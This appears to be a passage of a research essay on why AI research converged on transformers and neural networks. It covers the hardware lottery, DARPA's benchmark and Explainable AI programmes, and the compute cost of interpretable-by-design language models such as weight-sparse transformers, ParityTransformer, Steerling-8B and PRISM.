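If Sutton is right, the field converged on neural networks by learning what works. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg acknowledge that, on this view, shared chips would even make the contest fairer, because ideas compete on the same hardware and everyone benefits from improvements to it. The evidence from attention largely supports this view. Recurrent networks lost their lead once a better design ran on the same chips, reinforcement learning spread as soon as it worked, and MiniMax gave up its first hybrid because of poor quality, not habit. Large companies would also save a lot of money if they found a cheaper design that was equally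 good.

"More computation" is ambiguous because a method that scales well on GPUs may scale badly on other chips. Neural networks could not use much computation until GPUs, which were designed for video games, happened to suit them. A researcher who fairly compared methods on the hardware of the 1990s would have reached the wrong conclusion about neural networks.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also doubt that scaling the current approach is the only route. They cite a finding that doubling the computation reduces a language model's prediction error by only about 5%. By contrast, one algorithm for finding the nearest points in a set brought a speed-up similar to the 30,000-fold gain in hardware between the 1980s and 2020. Sutton's supporters can reply that an efficient algorithm usually also benefits from more computation, so discovering one would not contradict him.

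Both explanations can be true at different times. The transformer may have won on merit in 2017, given the chips of 2017, while the chips of 2026 may obscure the advantages of a better successor. As in Arthur's second example, the successor would look better only after it had been adopted as many times as the transformer has. The test between the explanations is therefore how rivals perform after comparable investment.

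| Test | Result if the leader wins on merit | Result if its supports hold it in place | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the rival its own fast code and tuned recipe | A gap remains | The gap mostly closes | Mixed. M3 matched full attention once MiniMax had built the code, but its sliding-window versions of M2 stayed behind on long texts |
| Enlarge both designs by the same factor | The leader keeps or extends its lead | The rival improves as steeply from a lower start | MiniMax's first hybrid looked equal when small and showed weaknesses when larger |
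| Introduce a different kind of chip | The order stays the same | The order changes | GPUs changed the order in 2012. No comparable change has happened since |
| Put more researchers on the rival | It improves no faster than the leader did | It catches up quickly with a small team | Nobody has made a controlled comparison |

The first two tests are the most practical. The evidence on them slightly favours merit, but it comes from designs that share nearly everything with the transformer. A fair trial of an approach that needs different chips or different training would cost far more, and almost nobody has paid for one. The hold of attention looks weak, but the hold of neural networks that run on matrix-multiplying chips is untested at scale.

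Sutton's argument is a particular problem for systems designed to be understood, because their designers often build in structure that suits human minds. It is less of a problem for some interpretable designs, which only constrain a network that still learns everything from data.

### Do coding agents make switching cheaper?

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, could make software less of an obstacle to leaving a paradigm. Much of what held MiniMax back in 2025 was missing code. If agents can write fast GPU routines for an unusual design, a small laboratory could test it fairly without a large engineering team. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that suit each other, which would address the hardware lottery directly.

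Reported uses of AI agents in AI research mostly improve the existing paradigm. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how M2.7 investigates failed training runs, edits the software around it and practises machine-learning engineering tasks. Companies naturally use their agents to improve the models they sell. These agents reduce the resources needed for work on the leading branch, and if they do so equally for the competing branch, the leader keeps its relative advantage.

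Agents may also be better at familiar work. When MiniMax used agents to set up software projects for training, the agents were less reliable outside Python because other languages need more complicated combinations of tools. The Alignment Forum contributor offered Python as a weak example of lock-in in 2019, and agents that handle it best could make it a stronger one. The training method also favours established goals because it relies on tasks where a program can confirm success, and it is much easier to confirm that a score went up than that a new paradigm is promising.

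Agents also don't remove the cost that Sun thought most important, the computation needed to find out whether a new design is worse. Making code easier to write would let people run more small experiments, but some faults appear only in a large model, which somebody still has to pay to train. Agents are therefore likely to help most with designs that can be shown to work at a modest scale.

The broader evidence on whether AI tools narrow research is mixed. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers in which AI tools raised individual scientists' output but narrowed the range of topics scientists studied collectively. Bekkerman and colleagues found that topics in computer science began converging long before language models became popular and did not converge faster afterwards. Their data end in 2025, and neither analysis covers coding agents specifically.

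A direct test would have engineers bring a non-transformer design up to production speed and make an equally ambitious improvement to a transformer. Half of the engineers would use agents and half would not. Agents lower the barrier to switching only if they save a larger share of the time on the first job than on the second.

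## What past government programmes did to the direction of AI research

Before companies took the lead, the US government was the main funder of AI research. It sometimes tried to change the field's direction for a limited time, as did Japan. Four of their programmes closely resemble the temporary interventions in the climate models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran three of them.

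| Programme | Dates | What the government paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Common tasks | First competition in 1987 | Research teams that competed for the best score on the same test data |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 to 1993 | Chips, parallel computers and rule-based AI for military machines |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Ten years, from the early 1980s | Supercomputers for future AI |
| Explainable AI | 2017 to 2021 | Systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them |

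### A new way to judge research

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace today's concentration on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to a change DARPA made in the late 1980s. Until then, the agency had mostly funded individuals. From 1963 it gave a few leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. These researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to tell whose ideas worked better. They demonstrated their programs on puzzles and simplified games, but these successes rarely carried over to harder problems.

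Speech recognition had been short of money since 1969, when John Pierce, a respected executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team would build a system to transcribe recordings it had not seen before, and DARPA would count the words it got right. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. According to a 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the idea began as a protection against fraud.

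Another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first competition in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities learned from recordings to find the words most likely to have produced a sound. Researchers had known about such models since the 1960s, but linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN unexpectedly won by a narrow margin. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical system won easily.

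Competitions of this kind, now called benchmarks, spread to information retrieval and computer vision. Conferences began to run their own without DARPA, and companies sponsored some of them. Eventually a paper usually needed a record score to get into a leading machine-learning venue. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has followed these programmes, credits the method with three decades of steady gains in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016). In *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), he adds that the teams' regular meetings to discuss results mattered as much as the shared data.

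So the practice outlasted DARPA's leading role in it, as expected of an intervention that tips a field. The intervention was not strictly temporary, because DARPA still organised most of its speech and language research this way in 2011. The purpose of the practice may also have changed since then. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks model builders choose to highlight now serve marketing more than measurement.

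DARPA chose the problems and the measure of success, but not the technique. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, describe this as the agency's usual style. They wrote their history with DARPA's support, but the first competition, in 1987, supports their account. It compared a rule-based system with a statistical one, and the agency learned from the scores which was better.

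### How a measure of success could narrow a field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks favoured deep learning because they reward only accuracy, whereas scientists in most fields also value theories that are simple or that explain something.

The effect took a long time to appear. In the 1990s and 2000s, data and computing power were scarce, so several methods scored about equally well and researchers could choose between them on other grounds. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions that people can follow, were popular in the early 1990s. Support vector machines, which have a clear mathematical foundation, took over in the mid-1990s. Many papers also included a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged researchers to design methods that needed little data.

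That changed after 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition competition with an error rate more than 10% below its rivals'. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. From then on, larger networks with more data reliably scored better, and the safest way to publish was to modify the current best network. Tables of scores largely replaced the plots of data efficiency, and theory mattered less because researchers could show progress without it.

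To support this account, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the competitions. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms related to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning surged in 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

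The paper counts are good evidence that research became concentrated, but much weaker evidence that the competitions caused it, because the data begin six years after the first competition and cannot show what changed in 1987. The link to DARPA depends on the interviews and archives, and officials who created the competitions may overrate their influence.

### Would deep learning have won anyway?

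An alternative explanation is that data and graphics chips made neural networks better, and researchers would have noticed this anyway. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the breakthrough to much larger datasets, better training methods and graphics chips. Koch and Peterson accept much of this, writing that deep learning won because it gained far more than other methods from data and computing, not because of a major new idea. Even Wayne, in an article with Liberman that Interactive AI Magazine summarises, credits growth in data and computing power as well as DARPA's methods.

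The timing supports this explanation. Researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years without converging on neural networks, and then converged within about a year of AlexNet. An earlier DARPA programme also supports the explanation. DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987 and funded them for eight years from 1988. According to Alspector and Dietterich, the networks clearly outperformed other methods in tests on speech, sonar and military targets. But ordinary chips improved so fast that they overtook the special ones DARPA had paid for, and theoretical work from the same period led to support vector machines, which then displaced neural networks for more than a decade.

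In the terms of the climate models, that was a temporary subsidy that failed to keep researchers on a lagging branch, partly because its results helped a rival. Neural networks came back when researchers began to train them on graphics chips. DARPA started a deep-learning programme in 2009, which may have helped prepare the field but can't be credited with causing the return.

Still, data and chips don't explain why the field judged systems by their accuracy. If conferences had also required systems to be understandable to people, or to learn from few examples, AlexNet's result would have been more mixed. The competition that made AlexNet famous was a benchmark built on the ImageNet dataset, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls inseparable from the deep-learning revolution.

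A newer version of Koch and Peterson's study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, makes a weaker claim, that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because people could not see how the networks worked, it became harder to judge them in any other way. This claim is easier to defend than the one in *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago description of Koch's research, which calls the move to benchmarks "pivotal" in the field's narrowing to deep learning.

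A scoring system can't produce progress by itself. In 1971, DARPA had already set numerical targets for speech recognition to be met within five years, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors in meaning. One system surpassed them using an early form of the statistical approach, but most of the field did not adopt that approach. Koch and Peterson also describe a 2017 competition in social science in which machine learning failed because the data were too sparse. In biology, by contrast, researchers had run regular competitions to predict protein shapes, and Google DeepMind's neural network effectively solved the task in 2020.

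Most plausibly, benchmarks determined which quality counted and helped the best-scoring method spread quickly, while data and chips determined when neural networks became the best-scoring method. Nobody can check what would have happened without DARPA's competitions, and other funders or companies might well have invented something similar.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost about $1 billion. The agency used fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project to persuade Congress to pay for it. The programme aimed to create machine intelligence for three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. DARPA planned to develop everything these needed at once, from faster chips and parallel computers to the AI software that ran on them.

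DARPA planned to use expert systems for the software, which reach conclusions by applying if-then rules that engineers write from interviews with specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second. But writing rules was slow. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a well-known medical system, had taken twenty person-years to write.

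The programme delivered the hardware but not the expert systems, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's book on the programme. As engineers added rules, the combinations multiplied beyond what any computer could handle, and the systems could not cope with sights and sounds. Four years in, DARPA was preparing to end its contracts with two of the leading expert-system companies, and the military projects turned to custom software. According to the same history, quoted by Koch and Peterson, many managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the research, so they judged it by how nervous the speakers were and how other grant holders reacted.

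In 1993 DARPA abandoned machine intelligence as a goal and continued the successful parts under the name of high performance computing. Parallel computers survived, and many of today's designs go back to projects the agency funded in the 1980s. A subsidised service that made experimental chips for students and researchers also survived. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989 and had helped with early graphics chips. By Roland and Shiman's account, a planning system from Strategic Computing saved more in the first Gulf War than the whole programme had cost. The review also traces today's self-driving cars back to the programme's vehicles, which barely worked.

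DARPA's funding of expert systems is relevant to interpretable AI. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, point out that early rule-based systems could list the steps they had taken, which made some explanation possible. DARPA wanted expert systems for what they could do, not because people could read them. In effect, though, it subsidised a branch of AI that was more readable than its successors, and this heavy spending did not make the branch competitive.

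The systems also became harder to read as they grew. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading expert-systems researcher, wrote that the field had no theory for enlarging them "without loss of intelligibility". A few rules are easy to follow, but tens of thousands that interact may be as hard to understand as a neural network. Designers of interpretable networks could face the same problem.

Roland and Shiman conclude that an agency like DARPA can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot make one work before it is ready. This fits expert systems, parallel computers and the neural networks of 1988. It is less useful for planning, because people usually decide only after a technology has failed that it was not ready. In 1983, many experts believed that expert systems were ready.

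### The Fifth Generation

Japan's project influenced the American one because Congress feared it. The Japanese government backed a ten-year plan to build supercomputers for future AI. *ARPA and SCI* reports that many observers doubted from the start that the plan would go far, and that much of the effort went into getting around the difficulty of handling Japanese on computers. Most Western evaluations call the project a failure, or at least not a productive use of research money.

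Its most visible lasting effect may therefore have been in the United States, where it helped pay for parallel computing. That is weak evidence against funding a particular technology, because Western evaluators had reasons to look for products that competed with American ones, and a project that fails commercially can still train people who later do good work elsewhere.

### Explainable AI

The closest precedent for subsidising interpretable models is DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which began in May 2017 and was due to last four years. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA intended the systems for intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether what a computer flags is important, and for operators who direct drones or other autonomous machines.

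DARPA's Explainable AI programme was based on the premise that performance and explanation conflict. Gunning and Aha write that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, while the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, are often the least accurate. They illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", meaning that its points do not come from measurements. Matt Turek of DARPA still used that label in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, where he drew the programme's new techniques above the old ones. Neither account gives a figure for the gap, so the programme offers no estimate of a compute multiple.

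DARPA encouraged teams to try three strategies. They could modify a neural network so that it learned features people could recognise, build a different and more readable type of model, or experiment on a trained model and fit a simpler one that behaved similarly. Only the second strategy would have given neural networks a competitor. Most teams kept a deep network at the centre of their system. The clearest exception was the University of Texas at Dallas, which used a form of probabilistic logic but still combined it with neural networks.

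Much of the programme was therefore closer to the variant of the climate model with permanent subsidies, in which scientists make dirty machines pollute less. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as a portfolio of methods from which developers could choose how much performance to trade for explanation, so the agency was not trying to replace opaque models.

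#### What DARPA measured

Each team had to report its model's accuracy compared with the best models that came without explanations, and to test its explanations on people. Gunning and Aha say that an explanation is only as good as its effect on the user, though an automatic score would have been convenient. The tests covered users' satisfaction, how well they performed the task, and whether they could predict what the system would do and knew when to trust it. Teams compared users who got full explanations with others who got partial ones, none at all, or a standard opaque system.

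About 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies by July 2021, most of them without supervision. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them sometimes made people do worse. A programme that measured only satisfaction would therefore have looked more successful.

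Some of Turek's results count against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A Berkeley team used explanation tools to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture before it gave its final answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. However, the classifier was still an opaque network. The result suggests that explanation tools can improve such networks, which helps the leading branch, but it is little evidence of how a readable model would perform.

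Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, found that many high-scoring agents trained by trial and error were too brittle to be usefully explained. If an agent has learned a trick that works only in familiar conditions, it may have no sensible strategy to describe. Accuracy scores had hidden this problem, which is a reason to test whether systems can be explained.

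#### Whether the methods spread

Turek lists two uses outside the programme. GE Healthcare worked with Rutgers University on explanations for a system that detects collapsed lungs, and a US intelligence research programme used a Carnegie Mellon tool to find image classifiers that someone had tampered with. A person using that tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. Turek's slides list no leading general-purpose AI system that adopted the programme's methods, but they date from the end of the programme and so can't cover later uses.

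Bad timing probably contributed. Most teams worked on images, video and simulated machines, but the transformer appeared in the year the programme began and shifted investment toward language models. Teams also had only four years to develop their methods while the field was changing.

The programme's standard of evidence did not become the norm either. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed papers that claimed people could interpret their AI systems, they found that half had not tested the claim on people. In speech recognition, by contrast, a team could hardly publish without a score on the shared test.

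### Changing the measure or funding a technique

Common tasks lasted longer than expert systems partly because, once DARPA had shown how to combine a dataset with a scoring rule, any conference could do the same without the agency's money. The competitions also didn't require DARPA to guess which technique would win, whereas Strategic Computing depended on its guess about expert systems.

The climate models suggest another reason. A subsidy raises the reward for research on one branch until the money stops, whereas a new measure of success changes the reward for research on every branch for as long as editors and employers use it. If that comparison holds, a funder who had introduced such a measure could stop paying and still influence the field. Strategic Computing's parallel computers also survived because they were useful to people who had no interest in expert systems.

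Funders have less control over what happens after they set a measure. DARPA wanted better speech recognition, and Koch and Peterson think it helped create a field that neglects explanation. A test of interpretability could go wrong in a similar way. DARPA's own measures included user satisfaction, and developers could raise that score with inaccurate explanations of the system that people like.

The more immediate obstacle is the cost of testing. Counting correct words takes almost no effort, but testing an explanation requires an experiment with people, which few laboratories will repeat for every version of a model. An interpretability score could also be abandoned, as plots of data efficiency were after 2012. Those plots measured something worthwhile, but researchers stopped using them once higher accuracy was enough to publish. An interpretability score would probably need to be inexpensive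 to measure, and editors or buyers would have to insist on it.

The government also has less influence than it had in 1987, when researchers accepted DARPA's competitions partly because money was scarce. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Today a government would need companies to agree to a new measure, or would have to make it a condition of something they want, as some current proposals would.

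Four cases can't establish any of this. They aren't independent. The Fifth Generation helped DARPA get money for Strategic Computing, and the review of Strategic Computing counts statistical speech recognition among its successes. DARPA also ran three of the four programmes, so its own practices may explain what the cases have in common. The programmes differed in budget, in the maturity of the technology and in how long anyone has followed the results, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of funding a measure instead of a technique.

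A better test would compare parts of AI that adopted common tasks at different times. If scoring narrows research, speech recognition should have concentrated on a few methods years before areas that adopted benchmarks later, and before graphics chips arrived. Koch and Peterson's paper counts can't settle this because none of their 14 venues is a speech conference, so they largely omit speech recognition, where the competitions began.

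## Interpretable and modular designs: can they replace opaque models, and how far behind are they?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ended in 2021 without a figure for how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. Since late 2025, several teams have trained language models that are interpretable by design and published at least part of the loss in performance or the extra compute required. These results make it possible to ask whether such a model does the same job as an opaque one, and how many times as much compute it needs.

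### Where readable models already keep up

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and reprinted DARPA's notional graph of it as an example. Her evidence came mostly from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact about it, such as a person's age. On such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

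Her best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Rudin's explanation is that many different models fit such data almost equally well, so a simple one is probably among them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on these near-best models, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. The set is large in practice, and the models in it can work very differently inside.

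The argument is weaker for language. A column such as age already means something to a person, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a language model has to learn useful features. Future arrests are also hard to predict, so a complex model can improve little on a simple one. In language, prediction error keeps falling as networks grow, so a small readable model does not match a large opaque one.

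A narrower version of the claim may carry over. Among large networks that predict text equally well, some may be easier to interpret than others, and a developer could train for those. The designs below do this in different ways.

### Setting most of the connections to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went furthest in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They started from an ordinary small transformer and limited each neuron to a few connections, hoping that the neuron would then represent one recognisable concept.

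They begin training with all the weights in use. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight at zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. They also widened the networks without adding nonzero weights, so each neuron has even fewer connections.

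To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searches for the smallest set of neurons and other internal channels that can do it, fixing each one it switches off at its average value. The parts left on are the circuit for that task.

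The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network made performance on the task collapse, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching closing mark.

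Another circuit decides whether a list inside a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and the same method also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

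Some circuits are less clean. For the bracket task, the researchers left out components with a further 1,217 connections to the rest of the network, and they say the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. But the benefit extends beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

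#### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They give this range in one sentence about the method's limitations, without a breakdown, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) repeat the range for training in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* when they compare that method with their own design.

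Chips are part of the reason that setting 999 of every thousand weights to zero saves less computing time than expected. GPUs get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On NVIDIA's H100, those circuits do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that routines that use the slower circuits save time overall when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Their training method couldn't use these routines because it computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, to select which to keep.

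This is partly another case of the hardware lottery, and the team thinks better software would recover some of the loss. But they argue that a chip built for sparse networks could not match a dense chip, because the extra wiring needed to send each weight separately would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. If they are right, a government could pay for special chips and still not close the gap.

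The models are also far from matching what a commercial system can do. They know only Python, mostly see 256 tokens at a time, and lose their interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge in 2026. Training on more text, a standard way to improve opaque models, improved these models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger and therefore harder to read.

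Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for study. They do not propose to replace frontier models, and say it would be infeasible to train an interpretable one this way. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Multiplying that by 100 to 1,000 gives roughly 400 to 4,000 times the computation used to train Steerling-8B, the largest interpretable model discussed here. Training methods have improved since 2020, so the true figure would be lower, but the model would still be very expensive to train for research.

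### Making the signals sparse instead

Mack and colleagues leave the weights dense and restrict the signals that pass between parts of the network. Neural networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, by packing several into the same numbers. Researchers often untangle them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained afterwards to rewrite the signals as a few active features from a long list. But these features may not be the ones the model uses.

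The ParityTransformer has the list of features built in. In each layer, before the part that processes each token separately, the model has to express its signal as a sum of a few features, and only those pass on to the next computation. A list this long would normally take up too much memory in every layer, so the model computes each feature from its position in the list. It writes the position in binary, counts the ones among selected digits, and sets a plus or minus sign based on whether the count is odd or even. A mathematical result guarantees that any two features are nearly independent. In the larger model, their overlap is at most about 0.045, where 1 would mean they are identical.

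To estimate the cost, Mack and colleagues trained dense models until they predicted text about as well.

| | Smaller pair (about 200 million weights) | Larger pair (1.3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text for the ParityTransformer | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Training text for the dense model | 2.13 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens |
| Ratio | 9.4 | 6.7 |

The larger ParityTransformer takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability, after allowing for the extra work per token. That multiple is far lower than the one for weight sparsity, but people can read less of the model. They know which features enter each step, but the dense weights that combine those features are still hard to follow.

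The multiple might be higher against the best possible dense model. The dense model with 1.3 billion weights was trained on only 3 billion tokens, which is very little for its size, and a smaller network trained for longer might have reached the same level with less compute. One large version that Mack and colleagues trained, with extra training goals meant to make its features clearer, scored 0.264 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 0.293 for the dense model. Their claim that their models match or beat the dense ones on every measure of ability is therefore not true of all the versions they trained.

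The ParityTransformer did at least as well on interpretability as a dense model with a sparse autoencoder attached, and better on tests of changing the model's behaviour through its features. But these models are still only about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Steerling and its concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. Such a model might classify an image of a bird by first predicting its wing colour and beak shape. In February 2026, Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B*, a language model with eight billion weights based on this idea.

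No list of concepts existed at that scale, so Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, made one automatically. Their software tagged millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as gradient descent, state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. They then trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer, trained to fill in missing words in blocks of 64 tokens. The new part is between the transformer and its output. It splits the transformer's final signal into three parts, and the score for a possible next word y is the sum of what each part contributes:

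score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + e·W(y)

Here k is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of concepts the model learned by itself, e is the remainder, and W(y) is the output weights for the word y. Because these terms are simply added, anyone can calculate exactly how much a concept raised or lowered a word's score. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

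About 88% of the score comes from concepts and the rest from the remainder e. The 88% includes the discovered concepts, which had no names before training and outnumber the labelled ones three to one. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving out the remainder, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

This makes the last step readable but leaves the earlier steps opaque. If Steerling recommends a medicine, a doctor can see which concepts made that word more likely, but not how eight billion weights arrived at those concepts. The labelled concepts are also mostly topics, so they are more useful for steering a model away from a subject than for detecting deception. Guide Labs itself says in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical paper, that Steerling is not fully transparent.

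A commenter on a forum post about *Steerling-8B* raised the more basic objection that a model trained to produce the right labels may learn to look interpretable while the labels have little to do with its decisions. The addition above partly answers this, because the concepts do enter the score. But a concept called "state elections" could still come to carry other information that helps prediction, a problem Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. They reduce the risk, but don't rule it out, by feeding the model the correct labels for part of training.

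#### How far behind is Steerling?

The company compares Steerling with open models of similar size that used more computation.

| Model | Computation relative to Steerling | Average score before instruction training | Average score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
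| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average, which is correct before instruction training. After instruction training, on a different set of tests, Steerling scores about 26% below the other models' average. LLaDA is the most similar model because it also fills in missing words. It used about twice as much computation as Steerling and scored 10 points higher before instruction training and 21 points higher after it.

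This doesn't show that the concepts caused the gap, because Steerling also differs from competing models in its training text, its block structure and its schedule for hiding words, which Madsen and colleagues later judged too aggressive. Their smaller experiments provide better evidence because they compared pairs of models trained with and without the concept part, over a thousandfold range of computation.

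They conclude that interpretability imposes a small offset that stays constant with scale. An offset that looks small on their graphs can still take a lot of computation to make up, because prediction error falls very slowly as computation grows. In their ordinary models, error fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.06. At that rate, making up a 1% higher error takes 18% more computation, and making up a 5% higher error takes about 2.25 times as much.

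The same arithmetic applies to Steerling's forecast. Madsen and colleagues used small models to predict an error of 2.61 for the full model. The actual error was 2.72, which they present as a close match. By the slope they fitted for this kind of model, closing that gap would take at least 1.8 times the computation. So the compute multiple for a design like Steerling is probably in the low single digits, though this is a rough inference from their curves.

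The concepts became clearer and more distinct as the models grew, but after instruction training the measured overlap between labelled and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86. The team did no reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the concepts would survive it.

### Prototypes, and the price of reading more

Two members of the Steerling team also worked on PRISM, which *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first prototype language model on this scale. Its approach comes from image classifiers that Rudin helped develop, which justify an answer by pointing to similar examples. PRISM builds each prediction from a few prototypes, each representing a cluster of similar passages in the training text. As in Steerling, a remainder covers what they miss. A developer can trace a bad output to the prototypes behind it and reduce their influence.

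Prototype models with up to 1.6 billion weights either beat matched ordinary models or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. The underlying transformer is unchanged. In a small experiment on children's stories, Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished opaque model, but got cleaner prototypes when they trained everything together from the start.

| Design | What people can read | Job it has done so far | Compute multiple |
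|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single connections in a whole circuit | Predicting simple Python code | 100 to 1,000 |
| ParityTransformer | The features that enter one step in every layer | Predicting general text, at about GPT-2's level | 8 to 14 |
| Steerling-8B | The last step, by concept | General text and simple instructions | Probably low single digits |
| PRISM | The last step, by prototype | General text, up to 1.6 billion weights | Probably close to that of an ordinary model |

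The more of a design's computation people can read, the further it falls behind opaque models. The estimates come from different tests at different sizes, so the exact ratios between the rows mean little. They also come from the teams that built the designs, and Guide Labs has a product that runs on Steerling. Still, the gap between a few times and several hundred times is too large to be a measurement artefact. A funder who asks for "interpretable AI" without saying how much of the computation has to be readable will probably get a design in which people can read little of it.

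### Modules that developers train separately

In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released FlexOlmo, a partial example of a modular system. It is a mixture of experts, a network that contains several sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them.

Normally a developer trains all the experts together on one collection of text. With FlexOlmo, each participant starts from the same public model and trains an additional expert on their own private text, without sharing that text. The institute then combines the experts. A publisher can later have its expert removed without anyone retraining the rest. The institute tested versions with up to 37 billion weights and reported that they did about 10% better than earlier methods of merging separately trained models.

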